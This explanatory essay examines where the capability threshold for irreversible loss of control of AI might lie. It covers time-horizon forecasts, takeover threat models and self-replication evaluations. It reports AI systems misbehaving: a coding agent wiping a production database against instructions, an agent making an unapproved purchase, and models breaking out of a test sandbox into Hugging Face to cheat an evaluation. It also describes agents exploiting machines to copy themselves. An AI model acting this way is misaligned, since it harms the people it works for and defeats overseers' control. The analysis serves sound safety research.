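# The unknown capability level at which loss of control of AI becomes possible

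## Two separate questions: what a model can do, and how much is too much

Loss of control of AI means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Some researchers expect that sufficiently capable systems could cause this, and that above a certain capability level people could not reverse it. The lowest such level is the unrecoverable threshold, which depends on the state of the world at the time. Nobody knows where it is. Developers and regulators still have to decide when to add safeguards and when to stop, so they set safety lines, which are capability levels chosen in advance to trigger action. They cannot currently tell whether a safety line is below or above the unrecoverable threshold.

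### Models, agents and if-then commitments

The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that engineers build one by setting up a structure of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an algorithm tunes on trillions of words of text. Nobody can tell from the finished weights how a model will behave, so developers learn what it can do mostly by trying it out.

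A model by itself produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a program that gives it tools, such as a command line, and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do. Ideally, skilled people first try hard to get its best performance, since a model that fails under one set of instructions may succeed under another.

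Evaluations gained a role in policy through if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. In the paper's main example, capability X, the "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Tests are usually easier than the real task, so a developer can leave a buffer by acting when the tripwire seems near.

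OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind by 2024. OpenAI's version at that time graded risks from "low" to "critical" and ruled out further development of any model that remained "critical" after safeguards. Anthropic modelled its framework on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter protection at each step. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but left the matching safeguards to case-by-case judgement. Companies also signed broader commitments at a summit in Seoul that year. Under *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they set their own risk thresholds and promise, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

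An if-then commitment depends on two judgements, whether the model has capability X and whether X is the right threshold. In the weapons example, choosing X is comparatively easy because the harm itself defines the tripwire, which is a novice succeeding with the model's help. Researchers can even study this threshold before any model reaches it, by having a human expert play the part of the future model and measuring how much novices gain. They can't do the same for loss of control, because no human expert can play the part of an AI system that escapes control for good.

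### Time horizons, a quantity that people can forecast

The measurement side is in better shape, and its best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. In its simplest form the curve is

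p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and is not even on every one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times had no prior familiarity with each task, much like a new hire.

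*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise each year. If that rate continued, the best public model of November 2027 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

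Whether it will continue is hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model from Anthropic had already reached about 12 hours by March, which made the guess look much too low. But the uncertainty range on that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the forecast may be less accurate than it looks.

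The scale itself has weaknesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the November pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

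A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes ordinary work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The models also did poorly on those of METR's own November tests that called for judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

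Time tends to settle disputes like these. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took four measures of capability, including time horizon, fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, and scored each curve on how well it predicted the later data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Several curves did about equally well, so the paper could not determine a precise growth rate, but more data will narrow the choice. Nobody can use the same procedure to find the unrecoverable threshold, because that would require at least one data point from beyond it.

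### The lorry and the bridge

Someone might predict exactly what the next model will be able to do and still have no idea whether that is enough to make loss of control possible. Similarly, a haulier can weigh a lorry to the kilogram, and predict its weight after the next pallet is loaded, without knowing how much an unmarked bridge can bear, and better scales would not help the haulier find out.

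| | Threshold located | Threshold not located |
|---|---|---|
| **Good forecast** | Developers know which future model would cross the threshold, and can stop before they train it. | Developers know what the next model will do, but not whether that is too much. |
| **Poor forecast** | Developers know what to avoid, but may overshoot it in a single training run unless they test often and stop early. | Developers know neither what the next model will do nor what would be too much. |

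In late 2026, developers are in the right-hand column, fairly near the top for software tasks with checkable answers and much lower for research judgement. Moving up the column helps with planning. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a company that expects a tripwire capability in a given number of years can hire and work to have safeguards ready by then. But the company has to define the tripwire first, and a better forecast does not determine where it should be.

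Capability scores don't show how close models are to the level at which an unrecoverable loss of control becomes possible. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) argues that benchmark results are useful mainly for ranking models, since a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. The threshold also depends on the world's defences, which people may be strengthening or neglecting while models improve.

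### The first critical try

A common way to deal with an unknown limit is to approach it slowly and watch for trouble. AI companies do much of their learning this way, by releasing a model, seeing what faults users and attackers find, and fixing some of them in the next version. This can work below the unrecoverable threshold because people can still respond after each failure, but above it a bad enough failure leaves them unable to correct anything.

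The "first critical try" is the first time people must get a system right when a mistake could leave them no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the phrase in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which claims that humanity is not on course to solve certain problems in time for that try. He does not call these problems impossible in principle, and he contrasts the situation with normal science, which has unlimited retries.

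Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* explains the reasoning (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people). Any theory of how to survive an AI capable of killing everyone has to come from experiments on weaker systems, because those experiments can fail without killing everyone. Unlike the dangerous system, the weaker ones will conclude, if they reason correctly, that they could not win. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can tell the difference. Planning to correct mistakes afterwards does not remove the problem, since the means of correction can fail too. In 1982, for example, NASA sent new battery software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no further update could reach the lander.

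Other safety researchers accept that there will be a first critical try but dispute how much it resembles what comes before. A commenter on the *Irretrievability* essay sums up the view of Paul Christiano, Joe Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris roughly as follows. If a given kind of misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) appears early, people can study it while they can still survive it. If it appears late, earlier AI systems free of it can do much of the safety work first. Whether the lessons carry over is then a matter of degree. Kraus similarly argues that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, do not make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and the first one past the point of no return. Without such a break, developers might learn enough from each generation of models to handle the next.

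This is a fair objection to the pessimists' confidence, but developers still need to know where the threshold is. If they knew it was ten generations away, they could use the first nine to learn how well lessons transfer, and use that evidence to decide about the tenth. But if it may be only one generation away, they may get no more lessons before they reach it. People who favour learning by deployment are therefore relying on a belief about where the threshold is, whether or not they say so.

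### Chimpanzees, humans and MIRI's reason for not knowing

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity as "flying blind, with no idea where the thresholds are". They say this is because nobody knows what carried humans past theirs.

A human brain and a chimpanzee brain have the same main parts. Humans have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no special organ for engineering. The most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger, and it grew to that size gradually. Yet only humans can plan and make a trip to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that small steps in the underlying machinery can add up to a very large change in what a mind can do, much as adding a little uranium can turn a nuclear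 reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

Communication or abstract concepts might have made the difference in humans, or it might have been something no one is looking for, or several abilities that each had to become good enough before the combination worked. Without knowing which, nobody can inspect a current AI and say how close it is to a similar change. A model three or four times larger might be enough, and models have grown by far more than that within a few years. Or the change might take a new architecture and another decade of research.

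The comparison is a single case from biological evolution, and the supplement notes that it may mislead because AI models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. The steps that transformed human life may therefore not be the ones that transform AI. The comparison is good evidence that such jumps can happen, but weak evidence about when they would. Yudkowsky and Soares's wider case doesn't depend on it, because they expect disaster from superintelligence whether it arrives quickly or slowly. They take the possibility of a jump as a reason to act soon.

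A jump in ability is also different from the unrecoverable threshold. A jump like the human one could make forecasts based on smooth trends fail when they matter most. But even without a jump, steady doubling of time horizons could bring AI systems to a level at which people can no longer take back control. That level depends partly on what people could still undo.

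## Stating the outcome: what counts as a loss that cannot be reversed

People have already lost control of AI systems in a limited sense and then regained it. Anyone who sets a safety limit below the capability level at which irreversible loss of control becomes possible has to distinguish that kind of loss from these recoverable cases. Official definitions differ on where one ends and the other begins.

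### Two official definitions

The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report has a narrower definition. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the last condition to require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

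The EU definition, read literally, already covers some past incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give two examples. A coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Operator, an OpenAI agent trained to ask before making purchases, bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The users could not reliably direct either system, but both were easy to stop, so neither case meets the International AI Safety Report's definition.

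A more serious case followed in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intruding agent, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that rogue AI is the wrong lesson to draw and that self-serving hype is pushing regulators towards the wrong fixes. On either reading, OpenAI had failed to direct its models reliably, but people regained control.

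Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters wanted to include mishaps like the deleted database. The Code also requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market and to be able to spread at scale, which a single deleted database hardly does. But even a stricter reading covers losses that people could reverse. The EU wording is therefore reasonable for deciding when to investigate an incident, but it describes the unrecoverable threshold poorly. The International AI Safety Report comes closer, although its definition still includes losses from which recovery is possible but "extremely costly". Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems could not cause a loss this severe, and the containment at Hugging Face five months later is consistent with that.

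### Apollo's three grades

To find out what people mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome and that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

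The team rated each scenario on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the AI system and interrupt the harm already under way. They used cost as a stand-in for both. An outcome that costs D dollars scores

100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that one dollar scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The 12 scenarios ran from $30 billion, a score of 71, up to the maximum.

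On this scale the team marked out three grades:

- **Deviation** covers limited harm that people can easily contain, such as the deleted database. It ends at about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. The figure is the highest economic threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
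- **Strict loss of control** covers damage that is both maximal and permanent. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

The grades are useful, but the scores behind them do not measure irreversibility. The team could not put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both ratings. The chart therefore cannot show a permanent loss with a low dollar cost, or a very costly one that people reverse within a month. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain, and they acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is easy to calculate. In practice, their strict grade amounts to extinction. A future in which everyone survives but nobody can ever regain control would also be past the unrecoverable threshold, and a safety line based on these scenarios could miss it.

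IST uses a different scale, with warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms). This scale has the advantage of tracking control itself, because a permanent loss of control need not cause much damage when it happens.

### Four positions from which AI systems could take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the threshold more precisely in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one or more AI systems would succeed in taking over if they tried. Until AI systems have such an advantage, people are safe because a takeover attempt would fail, but after that their safety depends on the systems not attempting one. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

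| Kind of advantage | What is true of the world | What would then cause disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents. | That agent tries. |
| **Coordinated** | A set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate. | All of them try, together. |
| **Correlated, short period** | People would lose power if a set of agents all sought it at around the same time, even without coordinating. | Each agent decides to seek power within that short period. |
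| **Correlated, long period** | The same is true even if the agents' attempts are spread over a long period. | Each agent decides to seek power at some point in that period, and people fail to correct the earlier attempts in time. |

Unilateral and coordinated takeovers become possible at different capability levels. Suppose agent A is so capable that only agents B, C and D can keep it in check. A has no unilateral advantage, because the others would stop it. But the four together may be stronger than everyone else, and if they can coordinate, they have a coordinated advantage. Adding AI defenders can therefore raise the threshold for a unilateral takeover while making a coordinated one possible. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent or delay a coordinated takeover by denying AI agents private communication channels, or by relying more on defences that are not agents.

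Carlsmith considers short-period correlation even harder to avoid, because cutting those channels would not prevent it. AI agents might seek power at around the same time without communicating, for instance because a war had made success more likely for all of them, or because one agent's visible attempt prompted the rest. A longer gap between attempts gives people more time to respond. If one agent escapes in January and another in July, people may have dealt with the first escape before the second, but they probably won't have if the escapes are three days apart.

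The kind of advantage that arrives earliest also requires the most to go wrong. Long before all AI agents were at all likely to turn on humanity at once, humanity might be unable to survive it if they did. A regulator who set the line there would be very cautious about AI capabilities, but crossing it might add little risk. Setting the line at unilateral advantage would be easier to justify to developers but could come too late. Carlsmith also observes that some groups of people may already hold something like a coordinated advantage over their own countries. Armies are an example, and most do not stage coups, partly because of their soldiers' motives.

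A developer who tests one copy of a model by itself learns something about unilateral advantage, but little about what thousands of copies could do together or alongside another company's models.

### The same model in two worlds

Bengio and colleagues write that the risk of losing control also depends on a model's surroundings: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new servers or copy its own weights elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot lacks those opportunities.

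Suppose a model can lock everyone else out of any data centre where it has administrator rights, but cannot break into one where it has none. Suppose also that the world has 1,000 large data centres and copies of the model administer ten of them. If the copies try to seize control, engineers elsewhere disconnect those ten sites and at worst lose what was on them, so in this case the model is below the unrecoverable threshold.

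In another version, copies of the same model administer 950 sites, including those that run the engineers' communications, the electricity grid's control software and the monitoring that should raise the alarm. If enough copies act together, the engineers may not find out in time, and the tools they need to respond will be on machines they can no longer use. The model is plausibly above the threshold in this version, although its weights and its results on every capability test are the same in both. If the second version also had manual controls for the grid, a separate communications network and a monitoring system built on unrelated software, the model may fall below the threshold again.

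A model can cross the threshold without further training if its customers give it more access. Earlier test results would still describe the model's capabilities accurately, but they would no longer reflect the danger. Defences may already be behind. IST ran two exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current and near-future models.

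Stix and colleagues use "state of vulnerability" for a world in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. If that is right, ignoring the threshold would be unsafe even if misalignment were completely solved. They recommend limiting access and permissions now, partly because nobody agrees on which capabilities matter or how much of each is too much.

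### Losses without a takeover

All of this assumes that AI systems act against people's wishes. Some writers think control is more likely to end because people stop wanting to exercise it. They describe a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off, and a soft one, when people could still switch them off but no longer will because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on the systems. They expect the soft point to come first and to be about as difficult to reverse.

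In one small precedent, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users because the public liked it. OpenAI reversed the withdrawal even though GPT-4o had no power to resist it.

Critics reply that political will can return. Mass unemployment caused by AI, for example, might bring to power a government that is ready to shut systems down, in which case society would not have passed a point of no return. People who believe in the soft point answer that institutions could become so dependent on AI that no independent will to govern it is left. That seems possible, but it would be very hard to recognise at the time, because temporary unwillingness to act looks much like permanent unwillingness.

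*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how such dependence could become permanent without any sudden jump in capability or coordinated plan by AI systems. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more of the work, that reason weakens, and people who have lost their economic importance are less able to defend their political rights. People might grow richer for a while even as their share of influence shrinks.

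This argument is difficult to test because it concerns the combined behaviour of whole societies over years. It also doesn't fit neatly with the official definitions. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "passive" loss of control, through over-reliance on AI, from the "active" kind that their chapter covers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes both gradual disempowerment and rapid escape among the concerns that the term covers. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, the capability it requires may be fairly modest, perhaps AI that does most jobs more cheaply than people. The better warning sign would then be how many decisions and how much work people have handed over. They might lose control over a period rather than at a single moment, and be unable to get it back afterwards.

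Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also doubts that there is a sharp transition, and draws attention to an earlier one. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Russell's explanation. Let L be the time left until AI reaches the level at which people lose control, and S the time researchers still need to solve the problem of controlling such systems. The earlier transition comes when

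L < S

If the dangerous level is five years away and a solution is eight, the world has already passed this transition, although no dangerous system exists yet. Russell reports that most of the people he talks to think this has happened, but that is an impression from conversations, and nobody knows how far away either one is. People can reverse this transition, unlike the unrecoverable threshold. In the example, halting AI development for more than three years would be enough, provided that research on control continued. Russell's condition is useful because it accounts for time as well as capability. A safety line just below the dangerous level would leave no time for work that takes eight years.

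### Power instead of capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is a mistake to look for a capability threshold. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), divides the vague notion of intelligence into capability and power, meaning the ability to change the world. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence assume that more capable systems will inevitably become more powerful, and so focus on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and expect institutions, incentives and regulation to determine how much power AI systems get. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society, and that the risks arise when people deploy AI.

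The two worlds with 1,000 data centres support part of this view, since the danger there came from what people had allowed the model to do. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker if a model can get access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked their way onto the internet, although OpenAI had tried to keep them off it. Hugging Face then contained the intrusion, so the access did not turn into lasting power, which is roughly what a believer in resilient institutions would predict. One incident doesn't show how often that will hold for more capable models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

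If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a safety line should limit what AI systems are permitted to do, and regulators can enforce it one deployment at a time. This enforcement works only while people decide which computers the systems run on. An AI system that could copy itself to other machines and pay for them would no longer depend on anyone's decision to deploy it.

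## Candidate one: AI systems that copy and sustain themselves

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers, pay for them and keep running without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all identified it as a key capability in loss-of-control scenarios. The usual reason, given by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, is that there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left the machines it started on and begun to multiply. A company can switch off an AI system that runs only on its own computers, but stopping one that has replicated would mean disabling every copy.

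Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave a further reason, which is that nobody can put an upper limit on the risk once a system can replicate outside human control. A developer can roughly estimate the harm a system might do if it runs in a known number of copies in known places. If the system can multiply freely, the developer has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. At that scale, even a crude scheme such as blackmail could do great damage.

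### What a system would need

The system needs its own weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model would have to get its weights out of its developer's systems. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left this step out of their definition so that the definition would still apply if someone leaked or stole the weights. The system also needs computers with enough memory and suitable chips, and the skill to set itself up on them. It needs money to rent those computers, unless it takes them over. To persist, it has to recover from faults and survive people's efforts to remove it.

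A chain like this fails if any link fails. If each of four links works half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 6 per cent of the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a test in which an agent found weaknesses in other machines about 80 per cent of the time, exploited them in 53 per cent of those cases, and copied itself in 88 per cent of the cases where the exploit worked. The agent therefore succeeded about 37 per cent of the time overall, but it had ready-made tools for the copying.

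In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four AI agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, to test whether they could copy and sustain themselves. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, ranging from searching a computer for a password to obtaining a consenting student's login by deception. All the tasks were meant to be easier than real replication, so an agent that could replicate should have completed most of them. Only nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four of the easiest tasks. One agent, told to make sure its program always restarted, wrote a command that would have shut the program down. The team concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but that the tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

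### A red line crossed, or not

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The team told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the local device, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. Both were weaker than models that OpenAI and Google had developed and recently given their lowest risk rating for self-replication.

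The team's larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models ten times each. The copy now had to run in a separate container, which behaves much like a second computer. Eleven models succeeded at least once, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. No model with an average score below 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded in any trial.

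Located thresholds are rare in this field, and this one applies to one task under one generous set-up. The researchers' definition of self-replication covers only devices that the system already has access to. They put the login details for the new container in the instructions, and the weights were already on the machine where the agent was running. The agent had to work out how its own software fitted together, move it, find and install missing components, and start the copy. It did not have to earn money, find a computer or avoid anyone who wanted to stop it.

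The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tested more of the chain but never all at once. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up on new computers, and persisting. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is a lenient measure, because an agent that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would score above 50 per cent if the attempts are independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models did well on the tasks about obtaining computing power and less consistently on the others.

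The Fudan papers found that models could replicate, while RepliBench suggested that they could not yet do so. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged that both measured what they set out to measure. In their view, the studies differ in depth and breadth, because the Fudan team tested a few steps joined together and RepliBench tested many steps separately. Neither showed an AI system replicating for long against realistic obstacles, and Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence up to August 2025 as "speculative" because it was mixed.

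Another explanation for the companies' low ratings, from Pan and colleagues, is that the companies failed to draw out their models' best performance. That may be part of the reason, since the companies published few details of the programs they put around their models. But the companies also set different tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. In 2025, a regulator whose only criterion was "capable of self-replication" would have found that the same generation of models both met and failed it, depending on the evaluation.

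### Where models stood in 2026

Air and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures showing that AI systems' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Their own experiments, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, combined more of the steps needed for replication. An agent received one instruction and the address of another machine, and had to break in, install a model there and get the copy to answer questions.

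The success rate rose from 6 per cent of runs with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For OpenAI's models, it rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which were more than half of GPT-5.4's runs. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights.

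Qwen models copied themselves. One with 27 billion parameters, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started it on a machine in Canada with one instruction. In two hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

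| | RepliBench | Pan and colleagues (2025) | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Separate tasks on getting them out | Already on the agent's machine | Already on the agent's machine |
| **Computers and money** | Separate tasks on obtaining resources | Researchers supplied the login | Agent broke into a machine that researchers had prepared |
| **Persisting** | Separate tasks | Side experiments only | Copies went on to new targets, with nobody trying to remove them |
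| **Links joined in one run** | No | Yes | Yes |

The targets were easy to break into. Each had a single simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agents also did not have to search for targets, and Air and colleagues think that finding poorly protected machines with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Security experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving the hundreds of gigabytes in a modern model across a company's monitored network would attract attention.

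That objection is weaker for small models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe tests at Anthropic of whether models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that self-replicating small models would be possible soon after.

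Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four out of five trials. The devices were simulated and had an entry point with no password, so Anthropic's team called the result an upper bound. The team also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 real television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so a passage of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

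Of the abilities an AI system would need to copy and sustain itself, earning money is the least tested. None of the replication experiments required an agent to earn what it needed to keep running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls AI systems that pay for their own operation a near-term possibility, and points out that people already use agents for trading and freelance work. But people set up those agents and can stop them.

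AI agents could also spread without copying the model they run on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, describes how agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw consist of small text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, that direct a model running elsewhere. Copying these files is far easier than copying the 119 gigabytes of the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests. But such agents would still depend on whoever runs the model, and a company that noticed them could cut them off, so they could only avoid being shut off by using a model that nobody controls.

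### How large a population could grow

In 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes set out METR's analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control acquire resources and evade shutdown. They saw no decisive barrier to a population of agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. They also thought competent agents could hide much of their computing across many scattered sites, so authorities might be unable to shut them all down. But they were unsure whether such a population would become an important threat, because several things would have to go wrong together.

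The cost of renting chips limits how many copies of an AI system could sustain themselves. Air and colleagues put the rent of a chip that can run the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, a thousand copies would need to earn roughly $9 million to $18 million a year, which a successful criminal business might manage. A million copies would need $9 billion to $18 billion a year, and it's hard to see how they could earn that much without attracting attention.

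Copies on stolen machines need no money for rent, but people can clean or unplug those machines, so the population grows only if it gains copies faster than it loses them. Zhou and Freeman expect their household replicators to double within days. With a doubling time of three days, one copy could become a million in two months if there were enough vulnerable devices. To make the population shrink, defenders would have to remove more than a fifth of it every day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies just to detect an intrusion. Manufacturers could also fix the weakness that the replicator relied on, which would stop it from spreading to any device that received the fix. But a replicator that can work out for itself how to break into new devices would be harder to stop this way than an ordinary computer worm.

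This danger could also arise even if no AI system tries to escape unprompted, because a person could tell an open-weight model to spread. Users can remove safety training from such models, so it offers little protection. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, according to Air and colleagues, although another team found that over half of the models it tested attempted it when under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this tendency, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services that an agent runs.

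### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A population of self-copying AI systems that nobody can remove would be permanently outside human control. Under a literal reading, that meets the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, even if the systems are slow models on television boxes that do little except copy themselves. Most people who worry about an unrecoverable loss of control mean something much worse. Self-spreading malware is already a routine problem, and people still run the world's governments, armies and power grids. Replication is not enough for a loss of control over society unless the copies can also defeat people's efforts to contain the harm they do.

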